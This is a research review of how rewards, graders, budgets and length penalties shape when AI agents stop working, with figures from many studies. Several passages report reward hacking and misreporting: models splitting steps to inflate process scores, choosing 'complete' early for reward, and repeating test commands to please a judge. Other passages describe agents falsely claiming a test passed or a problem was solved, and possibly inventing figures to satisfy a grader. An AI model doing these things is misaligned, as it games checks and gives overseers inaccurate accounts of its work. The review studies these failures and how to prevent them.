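Report-writing agents face more uncertainty, because a report has no single correct answer and the agent usually can't see the rubric. A reward for coverage gives them another reason to search, since any omission could lower the score. It could plausibly turn two useful searches into four or five. But DR Tulu-8B trained on such rewards for 4,000 steps and still averaged three or four calls, so in that run either the effect on searching was small or the limits on output and tool calls held it back. On present evidence, the lack of a penalty for searching is the largest cause of excess searches, followed by uncertainty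 and then rewards for comprehensiveness. The order of the last two is a judgement and could change for agents with larger budgets. Rewards for coverage seem to affect the length of the text much more than the number of searches, as the medical experiments showed.

Two experiments come close to testing this directly, because they change the rubric and keep the rest of the training setup the same. In *DR Tulu*, one version of the agent trained for 500 steps with the same general rubric for every question. That rubric's first instruction was that the report should "cover content as comprehensively as possible". Another version trained on specific rubrics, which a language model wrote after searching for each question. The general rubric left the average benchmark score almost unchanged (54.7 before training, 54.8 after) and lowered the score on three of the four benchmarks. The specific rubrics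 raised the average to 56.7.

*DEEPRUBRIC* made a similar comparison over 75 steps. Rubrics from its tree of sub-questions produced an average score of 67.1, compared with 64.8 for rubrics that a language model wrote from the question alone and 63.3 for rubrics it wrote after a search. Every version had the same search bonus, questions and tools.

Both experiments show that the choice of rubric affects report quality, but they compare benchmark scores, not the number of searches. If the agent with the general rubric in *DR Tulu* searched more than the one with specific rubrics, that would be good evidence that rewarding comprehensiveness causes extra searching. Without those counts, no study described here isolates the grader's effect on searching.

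### Using up an allowance

Over-searching wastes money and time, but it is not resource acquisition. When the episode ends, an agent that made 20 permitted searches has no more access, money or computing power than one that stopped after five. It has only used up more of what the task granted, which is a mild form of overuse compared with seizing resources without permission.

The waste can still be substantial. *DR Tulu* estimates that a question costs about $0.002 with DR Tulu-8B, $0.03 with Tongyi DeepResearch and $1.80 with OpenAI Deep Research. OpenAI Deep Research's answers were more than three times as long as DR Tulu-8B's and scored slightly lower on the rubric. Much of the cost difference comes from the price of the underlying models, not the number of searches, though whoever runs the agent pays for both.

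The DR Tulu agent could use up search credits but not acquire more. When the project ran out of credits, the agent could only retry its failed searches, because it had no tool for buying credits or opening another account, and the developers refilled the account themselves.

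## How does an agent decide that its work is finished?

A long task ends when the agent chooses to stop, when an outside grader accepts the work, or when a limit cuts the run off. The training reward affects which ending the agent learns to aim for and can push it to stop too late or too soon. Research agents often search more than they need to, but on long tasks the better documented failure is declaring the work complete while much of it is missing.

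### When the agent decides

In most agent software, the model ends a run by calling a tool with a name like "finish" or by replying without calling any tool. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) points to more than a dozen agent frameworks in which the model's own signals help determine whether a run continues.

If the only reward is a score for the finished market report, even a tiny expected gain justifies another step, because a score earned at step 50 counts as much as the same score at step 5. Some forms of reinforcement learning discount later rewards, multiplying them by a number just below 1 for each step of delay. On the invented search curve used earlier, a discount of 1% per search would make the agent stop after 23 searches, compared with 22 under a search penalty of 0.01.

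An agent graded on its final score can still do better by stopping if more work might do damage. Suppose another round of edits to a spreadsheet has a 6% chance of adding 0.05 to the score and a 2% chance of breaking a formula and losing 0.3. The expected change is 0.003 − 0.006, or −0.003, so the agent should submit what it has.

This reasoning assumes that the score measures the state of the work. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), a paper on training models to navigate screens, describes a run in which the reward depended mainly on the model's output in the last turn. Early in training, the reward rose quickly while the outputs became much shorter, because the model had learned to choose the "complete" action too early or too often. A simpler, unified set of actions fixed this. If a grader mostly checks whether the last action looks right, a policy can earn the reward by reaching that action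 sooner.

### Rewards for each step

Some trainers also reward individual steps, so the policy learns from more than one number per episode. If every valid step earned 0.02, fifty steps would earn as much as a perfect report, and the agent would get the most reward by continuing until the limit.

Rewarding the average quality of the steps doesn't remove this incentive. *ScalePRM* (2025) trained models on mathematics with a reward that gave 40% of its weight to the share of reasoning steps judged correct. The models split simple operations into many tiny steps, which can raise that share. For example, a solution with three correct steps and one wrong one scores 75%. Splitting the correct part into 19 steps raises the score to 95% and the total reward by 0.08, although the solution is no better.

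Other ways of counting steps favour too few of them. Another reward in *ScalePRM* divided credit by the number of steps, and models put the whole solution into a single step to score one out of one. *Stop Summation* (2025) had a similar result with a method that subtracted an average reward at every step. When two solutions earned the same total, the longer one lost more, and the model moved towards one-step solutions. Both papers counted steps in written reasoning, but the arithmetic would be the same for an agent's actions, such as searches or file edits.

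In *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), part of the reward for tool-using agents comes from an AI judge that looks for good working habits, such as repeated attempts to fix and retest code. An agent could satisfy the judge by running the same test command several times. The developers added automatic checks that give a step −1 for repetition, commands that do nothing and similar tricks, and 0 otherwise. An agent can't gain reward from these checks by taking more steps. But the checks don't penalize ordinary steps either, so they discourage fake work without giving the agent a stopping point.

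### When a limit cuts the run off

What an agent learns from a time limit depends on how unfinished work is graded. If the grader scores whatever exists when time runs out, the agent loses nothing by working until the last second. If unfinished work earns a low fixed reward, the agent has a reason to submit in time.

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to handle tools safely and gives a fixed score of −0.5 as a penalty to any run that fails to reach its stop condition, usually because it hits the token limit. A run that does reach the stop condition gets a rubric score between −1 (no criteria met) and 1 (all criteria met), minus 0.6 if the final response contains no reasoning.

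Suppose an agent could submit now and score 0.6, and the next step has a 5% chance of hitting the limit. If a cut-off run is penalized with a score of −0.5, the step is worth taking only if it would add more than about 0.058 to the score. If a cut-off run scored 0 instead, a gain of about 0.032 would be enough. The penalty makes the agent more careful near the limit. Far from the limit, the chance of a cut-off is close to zero and any gain justifies another step, so the penalty works as a deadline but doesn't help the agent judge when the work is sufficient.

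The penalty can also backfire on hard tasks. A finished run that meets less than a quarter of its criteria scores below −0.5, so an agent expecting to do that badly would score higher by running out of tokens. And if the limit cuts off all eight of an agent's attempts at a task, they all score −0.5, and group-relative training has no difference between them to learn from.

### Stopping too soon on long tasks

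*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines two opposite errors. A "termination miss" occurs when an agent keeps reasoning or calling tools after giving its final answer. "Premature termination" occurs when an agent stops before meeting the task's end conditions. Benchmarks reveal much more about the second error, partly because most of them check only the finished work, so an agent that completes a task and then spends another hour polishing it still counts as a success.

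*SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 1,050 business tasks of increasing size, in areas such as finance, logistics and manufacturing. It measured a task's size by the number of tokens in the tool calls and results of a successful reference run, which ranged from 64,000 to a million. On average, the models completed 90.4% of the individual goals in the smallest tasks and 46.8% in the largest.

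In many of the failed runs on the largest tasks, the agent stopped early. Liu and colleagues looked at failed runs in which the agent had submitted a final answer, and counted those where it had met less than a quarter of the goals and used less than half of its permitted tool calls. These early exits made up 2.4% of such runs on the smallest tasks, 15.3% at 256,000 tokens and 54.0% on the largest.

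Part of the explanation may be that persistence helped less on large tasks. Among runs that had already hit a problem, allowing more tool calls raised goal completion from 61.0% to 88.6% on the smallest tasks, but only from 51.2% to 56.9% on the largest. Still, when an agent is scored on its finished work, even a small expected gain is a reason to carry on, and these agents had plenty of calls left.

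How incomplete runs end varies between benchmarks. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), agents pursue cases on behalf of patients and may take up to 150 actions. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 744 (71%) ended because the agent called "finish" with required work still open, and 219 ended at the action limit. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), 17 models had 90 minutes for each of 46 technical tasks. Of 660 unresolved runs, 518 (79%) hit the time limit and 124 (19%) ended because the agent stopped. But the grader gives partial credit for whatever exists at the end, so working until the time limit was sensible, and the timeouts aren't evidence of poor judgement about when to stop.

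In 14 of the early exits in Li and colleagues' tests, the agent had already earned at least 0.75 of the available score. Seven models stopped on the same legal task with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. Most of the score came from hidden tests, so an agent that had fixed every visible fault could easily believe it had finished. That explanation doesn't fit other early exits, such as Kimi K2.6's, which had an average score of 0.11. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a research agent that stopped after four turns, about 65 seconds in, with a hypothesis but no experiment. It said it was ready for the next instruction and scored zero.

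*BABA-Bench* also tested why agents leave work undone. When the researchers supplied a verified route through each case, Gemini 3.7 Flash's strict pass rate rose from 29.8% to 91.5%, and Muse Spark 1.2's rose from 44.0% to 97.2%. Most of these failures therefore came from not knowing what remained to be done. An agent that can't see a next step has no reason to continue, and it wouldn't learn what that step is from a stronger incentive.

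Agents are also unreliable at reporting their own progress. Wang, Wang and Wu added a rule to a customer-service benchmark requiring agents to end each reply with a label for the current stage of the task. GPT-5.5 and the older GPT-4.1 chose the right label at least 87% of the time before acting and after completion, but at most 11.5% of the time in between. When they were wrong mid-task, they usually named a stage they had already passed, and less often claimed to have finished. In one run, the agent declared a phone problem solved when the connection speed was 27.5 megabits per second, although the task required at least 200.

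Newer models made the opposite mistake of labelling finished work as unfinished. GPT-6 Astra labelled every mid-task stage correctly once Wang and colleagues ignored a formatting error, but it recognized completion only 48.1% of the time, and its wrong labels all named an earlier stage. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 showed the same pattern less strongly. Some of these errors may come from a different reading of "resolved", since an agent that hands a customer to a human may not label the problem that way. The labels also don't show that Astra works for too long, because labelling a stage is different from deciding to stop, and Astra took fewer turns than its rivals on the GDPval tasks.

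One remedy is to require evidence before an agent may finish. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) compared a controller that enforces this with one that doesn't, on 22 tasks that began in an incomplete state. The ordinary controller stopped too early in 40 of 66 runs, while the one that required evidence never did. The improvement had a drawback, and such a rule can in principle also keep an agent working on a task that it has finished but can't prove is finished.

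### Putting the grader in the loop

A grader separate from the agent can also make the decision, as in Outcomes, a feature of Anthropic's service for running agents. According to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, a developer describes the deliverable and supplies a rubric. When the agent finishes a draft, the grader checks it against the rubric without seeing the agent's reasoning, and returns a verdict with an explanation.

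| Verdict | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Satisfied | The session goes idle |
| Needs revision | The agent receives the explanation and starts another cycle |
| Maximum iterations reached | The agent gets one closing turn, with no further grading |
| Failed | The session goes idle because the rubric doesn't fit the deliverable |
| Interrupted | Work on this outcome pauses, and the user can start a new one |

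A "satisfied" verdict ends the grading cycle, which is otherwise capped at 3 iterations by default and 20 at most. The verdict provides a pass mark, which a reward model's score alone lacks, and a report that exceeds the rubric gets no better verdict than one that just meets it. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes agents correcting their work until it is "good enough", and reports gains of up to 10 percentage points in task success over an ordinary prompting loop.

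In *Outcomes*, Nowicki and Bhat (2026) show a complete run on a one-page brief about the economics of fast-charging stations for electric cars, covering seven topics. The rubric was much stricter than the request. Where the request was for the economics of a named operator, the rubric required a net profit or loss from the company's annual or quarterly report, cited to the official filing.

| Draft | Searches and pages opened | Length in characters | Verdict |
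|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 7,607 | Needs revision: no figure for electricity demand charges, and a news article cited for the operator's loss |
| Second | 6 | 7,989 | Needs revision: the new source was a press release filed with the regulator |
| Third | 7 | 7,989 | Satisfied |

The run took about 13 minutes. The brief grew by only 5%, because the revisions dealt with specific faults. This is far less than the fourfold growth in the medical experiments, but the run is a single demonstration, and the instructions also limited the agent to six sources.

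The grader's final verdict missed an error. The rubric required each quotation to support the claim it accompanied, but for the operator's loss of $126.7 million, the accepted brief quotes only the headings of a financial table, which don't contain the figure. The error is small because the brief cites the right source, but it shows that "satisfied" means only that the grader found nothing wrong. The grader uses the same model as the writer, so it may miss some of the same errors.

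### Vague and unreachable criteria

A vague criterion can make the loop end too early or too late. Nowicki and Bhat warn that graders tend to approve everything unless the rubric requires them to produce evidence. A grader asked whether a brief "covers demand charges" can pass the brief after finding a paragraph on the subject. If the rubric instead requires a price per kilowatt or a share of operating costs, the grader has to find a number.

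Vagueness can also cause needless revisions. If a grader checks an adequate report against 12 criteria and has an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it on each, the chance of at least one wrong rejection is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. Nowicki and Bhat recommend telling the grader what to ignore, since otherwise it may keep raising matters of style or asking for work outside the task. An agent facing such a grader may never reach the pass mark.

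The effect of an unreachable criterion depends on why it can't be met. If the description and the rubric contradict each other, the grader should return "failed" at once. If the rubric demands a figure that nobody has published, the agent will probably receive "needs revision" until it reaches the cap, and the task will end without the work having passed.

Raising the cap then makes a false acceptance more likely. Suppose the grader has an independent 10% chance of overlooking the missing figure each time it grades the report. The chance that it approves the report at least once is 27% over three gradings and 88% over twenty. The agent may also invent a figure, which a grader that doesn't check carefully would accept.

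Outcomes runs when someone uses an agent, and the grader's verdicts don't change the model. If a developer instead trained a policy with a reward of 1 for acceptance and no penalty for rejections, the policy would have no reason to improve a report after acceptance, but it would have a reason to submit early drafts and let the grader find the faults. It would become more careful near the cap on submissions, because few chances remained. To get good first drafts, the developer would have to give less reward for later acceptances.

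### Goal-based loops in coding agents

Coding agents have similar loops. In Claude Code, a user can type "/goal" followed by a condition, such as all tests passing. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains that a small, fast model checks after each turn whether the condition is met, not yet met or impossible. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* describes a "/goal" command in Codex and advises users to name one objective and one stopping condition. LangChain's *Grading rubrics* documents a tool that lets developers add a grader loop to agents built on various models.

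| Tool | What decides that the work is finished | What it can check | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | A separate grader | The files, and sources it opens itself | 3 iterations by default, 20 at most |
| LangChain's rubric tool | A separate grader | The transcript, plus anything reachable with tools the developer adds | 3 iterations by default |
| Claude Code's /goal | A small, fast model | The conversation only | Optional, written into the condition |
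| Codex's /goal | Codex, once it is confident | The tests or files that the user names as proof | The user can pause or clear the goal |

The Claude Code evaluator reads only the conversation, so if the agent falsely reports that a test passed, the evaluator can't detect that the test was never run. Anthropic therefore advises users to state how the agent should prove the result. The evaluator can also mark a condition as impossible to meet, which ends the task without waiting for a limit.

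These commands can turn an open-ended objective into a bounded task. In an example from Anthropic's *Getting started with loops*, the user asks Claude to raise a web page's score on Lighthouse, a tool that rates web pages out of 100, to at least 90 and to stop after five tries. Without those two conditions, Claude could keep working for every remaining point. OpenAI also suggests the command for games and prototypes that Codex can keep improving, where the user has to choose a stopping point because the work has no natural end.

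The evaluators in Outcomes and Claude Code are much better at preventing an agent from stopping too early than from working too long. They check the work when the agent finishes a turn, and can send it back if something is missing. An agent that spends hours polishing before it first tries to stop isn't evaluated during that time.

### Drifting past a stated target

A clear target also fails if the agent loses track of it. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025, revised February 2026) tested this in *BioBlue* with four simple text simulations. Each simulation lasted 100 steps, and every model played it ten times. At each step, the model chose how much to consume or harvest, then saw the new state and a separate reward for each objective.

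- In the first simulation, the model harvested a resource that regrew faster when more of it remained.
- In the second, it kept one level, such as an internal body state, close to a target despite random changes.
- In the third, it kept two independent levels close to their targets.
- In the fourth, it divided up to 10 units per step between two goals, each of which gave smaller rewards as its total grew.

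The models mostly succeeded when they had one target. When they had two, they often behaved sensibly at first, then kept consuming for one objective far beyond its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini managed both levels for 41 steps, then began to raise the second, which ended 227 units above its target when the permitted deviation was 10.

In a more extreme run, the same model raised its consumption by five units at a time, and by step 99 the second level was 10,984 units too high. Under the published formula, that step earned 325 points for consumption and lost 109,840 for exceeding the target. Both numbers were available to the model. Stopping would have scored far better, so the model was not successfully maximizing a badly designed reward.

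The fourth simulation shows a similar disregard for diminishing returns. From step 11 onward, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all 10 units into the first goal and none into the second. By the end, another 10 units would have earned about 0.9 points on the first goal and 6.3 on the second, before counting the penalty for imbalance. A hint in the instructions that balance helped improved the results but did not eliminate the failures.

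Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations, including that models maximize by default and that they imitate their own earlier actions. Imitation seems to fit the steady rise from 15 to 20, 25 and 30 units particularly well, but the experiments can't distinguish it from default maximizing. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also don't report how often each failure occurred, and they selected the published examples to illustrate failures.

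The two models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, are old, and nobody appears to have published a replication with current ones. The nearest later evidence comes from a game in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), where players can keep pursuing a goal or switch to a better one. People tend to stay with a goal after it has stopped being the best choice, and GPT-5 did so even more. However, this is persistence with the wrong goal rather than a failure to stop at a target.

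*BioBlue* also involved no training, and its rewards were only text in the conversation. The drift therefore can't show what a policy learns from a reward model or rubric, but it does show that these models could overshoot a target even when no grader was rewarding them for more.

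## Can prices, budgets and pass marks restore a stopping point?

Developers have four main ways to keep an agent from working too long: a price for each search or token, a hard budget, a penalty that starts beyond a certain length, and a reward that levels off or ends at a pass mark. A price or a pass mark can make further work not worth doing, while a hard budget stops the agent even when further work would still raise the score.

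### One price doesn't suit every task

With a price *p* for each search, the reward after *n* searches is

score(*n*) − *p* × *n*.

On the market report's curve, 1 − 0.9^*n*, the sixteenth search adds 0.0206 and the seventeenth adds 0.0185. A price of 0.02 per search therefore stops the agent at 16 searches, as does a pass mark of 0.8.

If the developer sets the price of a search at 0.05, the agent stops after 7 searches with a score of 0.52, and the client gets a thin report. At 0.002, it makes 38 searches and scores 0.98, but 22 of those searches are unnecessary for a client who needs only 0.8. Above 0.1, the price of even the first search is more than it adds to the score, so the agent writes the report from memory.

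A price that suits this report may also be wrong for the next one. A search might close 30% of the remaining gap on an easier task but only 3% on a harder one.

| Share of the gap each search closes | Searches at a price of 0.02 | Score reached | Searches needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8 | 0.942 | 5 |
| 10% | 16 | 0.815 | 16 |
| 3% | 14 | 0.347 | 53 |

The agent does too much on the easiest task and far too little on the hardest, because with a price, when it stops depends on how fast its score is rising rather than how high the score is. If each search closes a share *k* of the gap, the agent stops once its score passes 1 − *p*/*k*. The developer could get at least 0.8 on all three tasks by setting each task's price at 0.32 divided by the number of searches it needs, but would have to estimate every task's difficulty before training starts.

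Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, make such estimates. They first studied 221 attempts by two Qwen3.5 models at GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, files and code. The models could have left out 68% of their tool calls without losing the evidence for their answers. For training, Ye and colleagues used 300 other tasks and had an AI judge work out in advance how many calls each one needed. A correct attempt then earns

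1 + 0.5 × tanh(γ × (1 − *u*)),

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, and γ sets how steep it is. The cost *u* is the number of calls divided by the estimate, plus the share of the necessary evidence that the agent never found. Repeated calls count twice.

With γ at 1, a correct attempt at a ten-call task earns 1.23 if it finds all the evidence in 5 calls, 1 if it takes 10, and 0.62 if it takes 20. Near the estimated number of calls, one more call lowers the reward by about 0.05 on a ten-call task and 0.17 on a three-call task. A failed attempt earns less than any correct one, however few calls it makes.

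Ye and colleagues trained models of three sizes, each with a low-effort and a high-effort setting that the user selects in the prompt. In five of the six combinations, the model answered more GAIA questions correctly than before training and made fewer calls. In the sixth, it matched its earlier success rate with 58.6% fewer calls. The results on four other question sets were less consistent, and the 9-billion-parameter model lost accuracy at both settings.

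### Learning not to try

A price can reward an agent for giving up early, as the hardest task in the table shows. Training can then teach a policy to skip calls it needs, as happened in the SAAS experiments with a fixed search penalty.

*Translate-R1* (Jayarao, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B to decide when to use a translation tool on tasks in 22 languages. With no price on calls, the model called the tool twice on nearly every input, even when the answer was a single letter. A fixed price for each call cut this waste, but it also discouraged translation from languages that the model barely understood. On questions in languages with little training text, the model scored 48.7 with the fixed price and 74.5 when the price applied only after enough of its attempts without the tool had succeeded. In widely used languages, the model scored slightly higher with the fixed price,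 at 82.0 against 80.7.

Changing the size of the fixed price didn't help. Jayarao and colleagues describe a feedback loop for penalties that compare attempts with each other. A lucky guess without the translation tool makes the attempts that used it look wasteful, so training discourages translation. Their conditional price protects against this because a few lucky guesses aren't enough to trigger it. The resulting model earned as much reward as the model with free translation, at 66% of the tool cost.

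*Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding* (2026) gives a formula for when tools stop being worth using. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses η, a tool that raises the chance of being right by Δ adds (1 + η) × Δ to the expected reward. If no available tool adds as much as its price, answering directly is always better. With η at 0.5 and a price of 0.15, a tool has to raise the chance of a right answer by more than 10 percentage points to be worth using. An agent that is still learning to search may not gain that much from a tool, and *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns against strong tool penalties early in training.

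Another way to discourage unnecessary calls is to reward precision, the share of calls that were useful. On its own, this also favours doing too little. When *ASTRA* (2026) trained agents on precision alone, the number of turns dropped sharply. Its preferred reward combines precision with recall, the share of the required sub-tasks that the agent completed, in a score called F1:

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

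For a task with four required steps, an agent that makes one useful call and quits has perfect precision but an F1 of 0.4. Four useful calls score 1, and a needless fifth lowers the score to 0.89. F1 therefore restores a stopping point without a separate price, but only for tasks where the developer can list the required steps. The market report has no such list, and with a rubric instead, the agent would have to guess which searches would count as useful.

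### Shorter answers at the same quality

Length penalties have a similar weakness. If the developer subtracts a length penalty from the quality score, a short answer avoids the same amount of penalty whether it is excellent or useless. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) found that subtracting a length term consistently lowered task performance, whatever its strength. The paper's alternative, GR³, multiplies the quality score by a factor that depends on length, so a short answer with a quality score of zero still gets a reward of zero.

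Multiplying doesn't solve the problem for reports that are close in quality, because group-relative training compares every attempt with the group's average. If three reports score 0.96, 0.97 and 0.98, and the first gets a bonus of 0.05 for being short, the average rises from 0.97 to about 0.987. The best report is now below average, so training makes it less likely, although nothing about it has changed.

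In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) found that GR³ reversed the sign of 11.73% of advantages with a finely graded reward, and 0.30% when they converted the same rewards to pass or fail. Pass-or-fail grading makes length control easier because all passing attempts have the same score, so the developer can favour the shortest without overriding a difference in quality.

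Weng and colleagues' own method, QGLAS, keeps the finely graded reward. It calculates advantages from quality alone, then adds a bonus to the shorter attempts among those of above-average quality. The bonus is larger when the above-average attempts are close in quality. Weng and colleagues trained two models on writing, advice and instruction-following, using a reward model as the grader. QGLAS produced responses about 30% shorter than training on quality alone, and achieved between 98% and 102% of its improvement. GR³ and another method achieved between 68% and 76% at similar lengths.

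These figures count the models' hidden reasoning as well as their answers, so the responses that readers saw may not have been 30% shorter. QGLAS also has no stopping point. It removes only the length that the grader doesn't reward, and training still favours a long report if the grader scores it above the average.

### Charging by the character on HealthBench

OpenAI penalizes length when it tests models on HealthBench, to offset the advantage that longer answers have (*GPT-5.6 — August Updates*, 2026). It ran several models at different verbosity settings, estimated how much length raised the score, and now subtracts that amount. Answers of 2,000 characters get no adjustment. On the main benchmark, each 500 characters above that length lowers the score by 2.99 points out of 100, and each 500 below raises it by the same amount.

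The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 1,514 characters, which raised its score from 52.1 to 55.0. The 10,890-character reply to "My baby has a fever" described earlier would lose 53 points. Adding text can still raise the final score under this formula, but only if it adds more than 2.99 rubric points per 500 characters.

The adjustment can change which model comes first. On HealthBench Professional, a version of the benchmark for clinicians' questions, *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives Claude Opus 5 an unadjusted score of 67.9 and GPT-5.6 Sol 62.4. After the adjustment, Opus 5 scores 57.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol 59.1. The deductions imply that Opus 5's answers averaged about 5,500 characters and GPT-5.6 Sol's about 3,100.

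The choice of price can also determine whether a model's score improves. *MeditronFO* (2026) describes a medical fine-tune of Apertus-70B that raised its HealthBench score by 10.0 points and lengthened its answers by 1,810 characters. At OpenAI's rate for HealthBench Professional, a deduction of 1.47 points per 500 characters, the gain falls to 4.6 points. At its rate for the main benchmark, the deduction for the extra text is 10.8 points, which cancels the whole gain. Neither result is certain, since OpenAI estimated both rates from its own models and *MeditronFO* used a different grader.

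Developers have started to design systems with the length adjustment in mind. *MDIA* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that answer clinicians' questions. Adding a limit of 3,000 characters cut their average answer from 4,383 characters to 2,789, and their score on HealthBench Professional rose from 61.7 to 62.7. The length adjustment alone adds 4.7 points for a cut of that size, so if the reported score includes the adjustment, the shorter answers met fewer of the grading criteria.

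As a training reward, the formula would favor extreme brevity too much. On HealthBench Hard, where the rate is 3.92 points, an empty answer with a rubric score of zero would earn 15.7 points. A weak model could find that score hard to beat. This doesn't matter much in a test, but a policy could learn to exploit it during training.

### Hard budgets

A hard budget leaves the reward alone and limits what the agent can do. The agent maximizes its expected score subject to

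number of searches ≤ *B*.

The market report agent stops at 16 searches with either a budget of 16 or a price of 0.02 per search, though a seventeenth search would still raise its score by 0.0185. If the developer increases the budget to 50, the agent with only a budget makes 50 searches, while the agent with the price still stops at 16. The cap on revisions in Outcomes is also a hard budget, since it can end the process even when the grader's latest result still calls for changes.

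Hard budgets are useful when a developer wants to limit spending without deciding how much work is worthwhile. In *RSIGym* (2026), a test environment for agents that carry out AI research, every service charges the agent's budget, and the agent can check its balance at any time. When the money runs out, even a training run in progress stops. The objective is deliberately open-ended, and researchers can vary the budget to see how much further an agent gets with a larger one.

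A budget has no effect if the agent would have stopped before reaching it. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) tested a standard agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro with tool-use budgets of 30 and 100. The agent averaged 13.8 searches with the smaller budget and 14.2 with the larger, usually stopping once it had a plausible answer. So an agent doesn't automatically expand its work to fill a budget, although a policy trained without a penalty for extra work may learn to.

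A budget can also be too tight. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes training Hermes 4, an open language model, to end its reasoning after 20,000 tokens. Its performance on benchmarks fell, so the developers chose a 30,000-token limit for the final model.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Any Budget*, combine a hard budget with a price. Their system, AnySearch, tells the agent how many searches it may make. A correct answer earns a bonus based on

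(budget − searches used) / budget,

which shrinks further if other correct attempts at the question used fewer searches. With a budget of 5, each search costs a fifth of this fraction, so the price falls as the budget grows. AnySearch also reduces the bonus on questions that most attempts get wrong, where the agent still needs to learn how to search.

In one test with Qwen3-4B, removing the bonus lowered accuracy from 37.5% to 34.8% and, judging by the reported efficiency figures, raised searches from about 1.1 to 1.5 per question. Keeping the bonus at full strength on every question gave an accuracy of 35.4%. The bonus improved both accuracy and efficiency, but it worked better when it was smaller on hard questions.

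### Free up to a limit

Many developers worry that a price will discourage necessary work, so they charge only beyond an allowance *L*:

score(*n*) − *p* × max(0, *n* − *L*).

With 10 free searches and a price of 0.02 after that, the market report agent still makes 16. With 20 free searches it makes 20, and with 50 it makes 50. It stops when the allowance runs out or when an ordinary price would have stopped it, whichever comes later. The allowance protects the agent from stopping too soon, but also gives it a reason to use every free search that might raise its score.

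*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) sets an allowance for calls because its main reward counts how many required steps an agent completes, so extra calls never lower it. The allowance is one and a half times the number of calls the task needs, so an agent can make six calls without penalty on a four-call task. The two spare calls leave room for a mistake, but the agent also has reason to use them on attempts that are unlikely to work, because they carry no penalty.

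An allowance needs a fixed reference point. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) sets the allowance at the median length of the correct responses in each group and applies the penalty mainly to the least useful reasoning steps. But some correct responses will nearly always be longer than the median and be penalized, so the allowance can keep falling as the policy learns to write less. Ye and colleagues fixed their estimates before training to avoid this kind of drift.

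Rewarding an agent for approaching a target length is riskier than penalizing it for exceeding one. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) points out that a model can reach the target by repeating itself. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that transcribes documents, warns that penalizing short outputs can give an empty output a higher reward than a transcript of half the page. The model's developers penalize only outputs that are too long, and reduce the credit for content when an output is too short.

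### Work that nobody counts

Every price and budget applies to something the developer can measure. If the developer puts a price on each search, the market report agent can ask for more results per search, read longer pages, or write a program that runs twenty searches and counts as one call.

*E-Bench* (2026) shows that the number of tool calls can be a misleading measure of work. When agents called tools one at a time, the number of calls had a correlation of 0.57 with performance. When they could call tools from inside a program, the correlation was −0.36. A single block of code could contain many calls, so a low count no longer meant little work. *E-Bench* tested existing models and didn't charge them for calls, so it reveals a loophole but doesn't show that a price would lead agents to use it.

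Even an accurate count of tool calls doesn't separate useful calls from wasteful ones. *RideWay* (2026) estimated from people's choices between two runs of the same task that an extra turn of conversation with the user bothered them about twice as much as an extra tool call. But when two runs differed only in the number of tool calls, people split evenly between the longer and shorter runs. Some of the additional calls were avoidable, and others checked that a plan would work.

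Charging for total spending would close some of these loopholes, because tokens, searches and computing time all cost money. But it would not count the reader's time. A 60-page report may cost only slightly more to generate than a 20-page one, but the client has to read three times as much.

### Rewards that level off

A developer can also change the score itself, so that improvements to good work earn less than improvements to poor work. In 2024, Wang and colleagues proposed this for reward models. Their transformation replaces a score *r* with

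log σ(*r* − reference), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*)).

Raising a response from the reference level to 1 point above it adds 0.38 to this reward. Raising it from 5 points above to 6 adds only 0.004.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared this with several later alternatives. They argue that a reward should have both an upper and a lower limit, whereas the log-sigmoid has a maximum of 0 but no minimum. Their method, PAR, removes the logarithm and uses σ(*r* − reference) directly. This lies between 0 and 1 and equals the Bradley–Terry probability, under the reward model, that the response is better than a reference response.

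Fu and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma2-2B, with each version of the reward. An AI judge then compared each trained model with the starting model, adjusting for response length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate against the starting model | Growth in answer length |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.1% | 123% |
| Score clipped to a range around its running average | 0.0% | 244% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 73% |
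| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 29% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 34% |

The log-sigmoid prevented most of the damage, but the policy ended up no better than it started. Clipping the score around its running average failed completely, perhaps because the upper limit rose along with the policy's scores. A fixed ceiling worked better. When Fu and colleagues gave no further reward for scores above 5, the policy exploited the reward model less.

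PAR's benefit was smaller under GRPO. Fu and colleagues attribute this to GRPO having no critic, the part of other algorithms that predicts future reward and becomes unstable when rewards are extreme. Another reason may be the way GRPO rescales rewards within a group. Three reports that are 5, 6 and 7 points above the reference earn 0.993, 0.998 and 0.999 under PAR. GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which turns these rewards into advantages of −1.36, +0.36 and +1.00. Training therefore still pushes towards the longest report if it has the highest score. A reward curve that flattens but never becomes level also needs a price, or a training method that doesn't rescale the differences.

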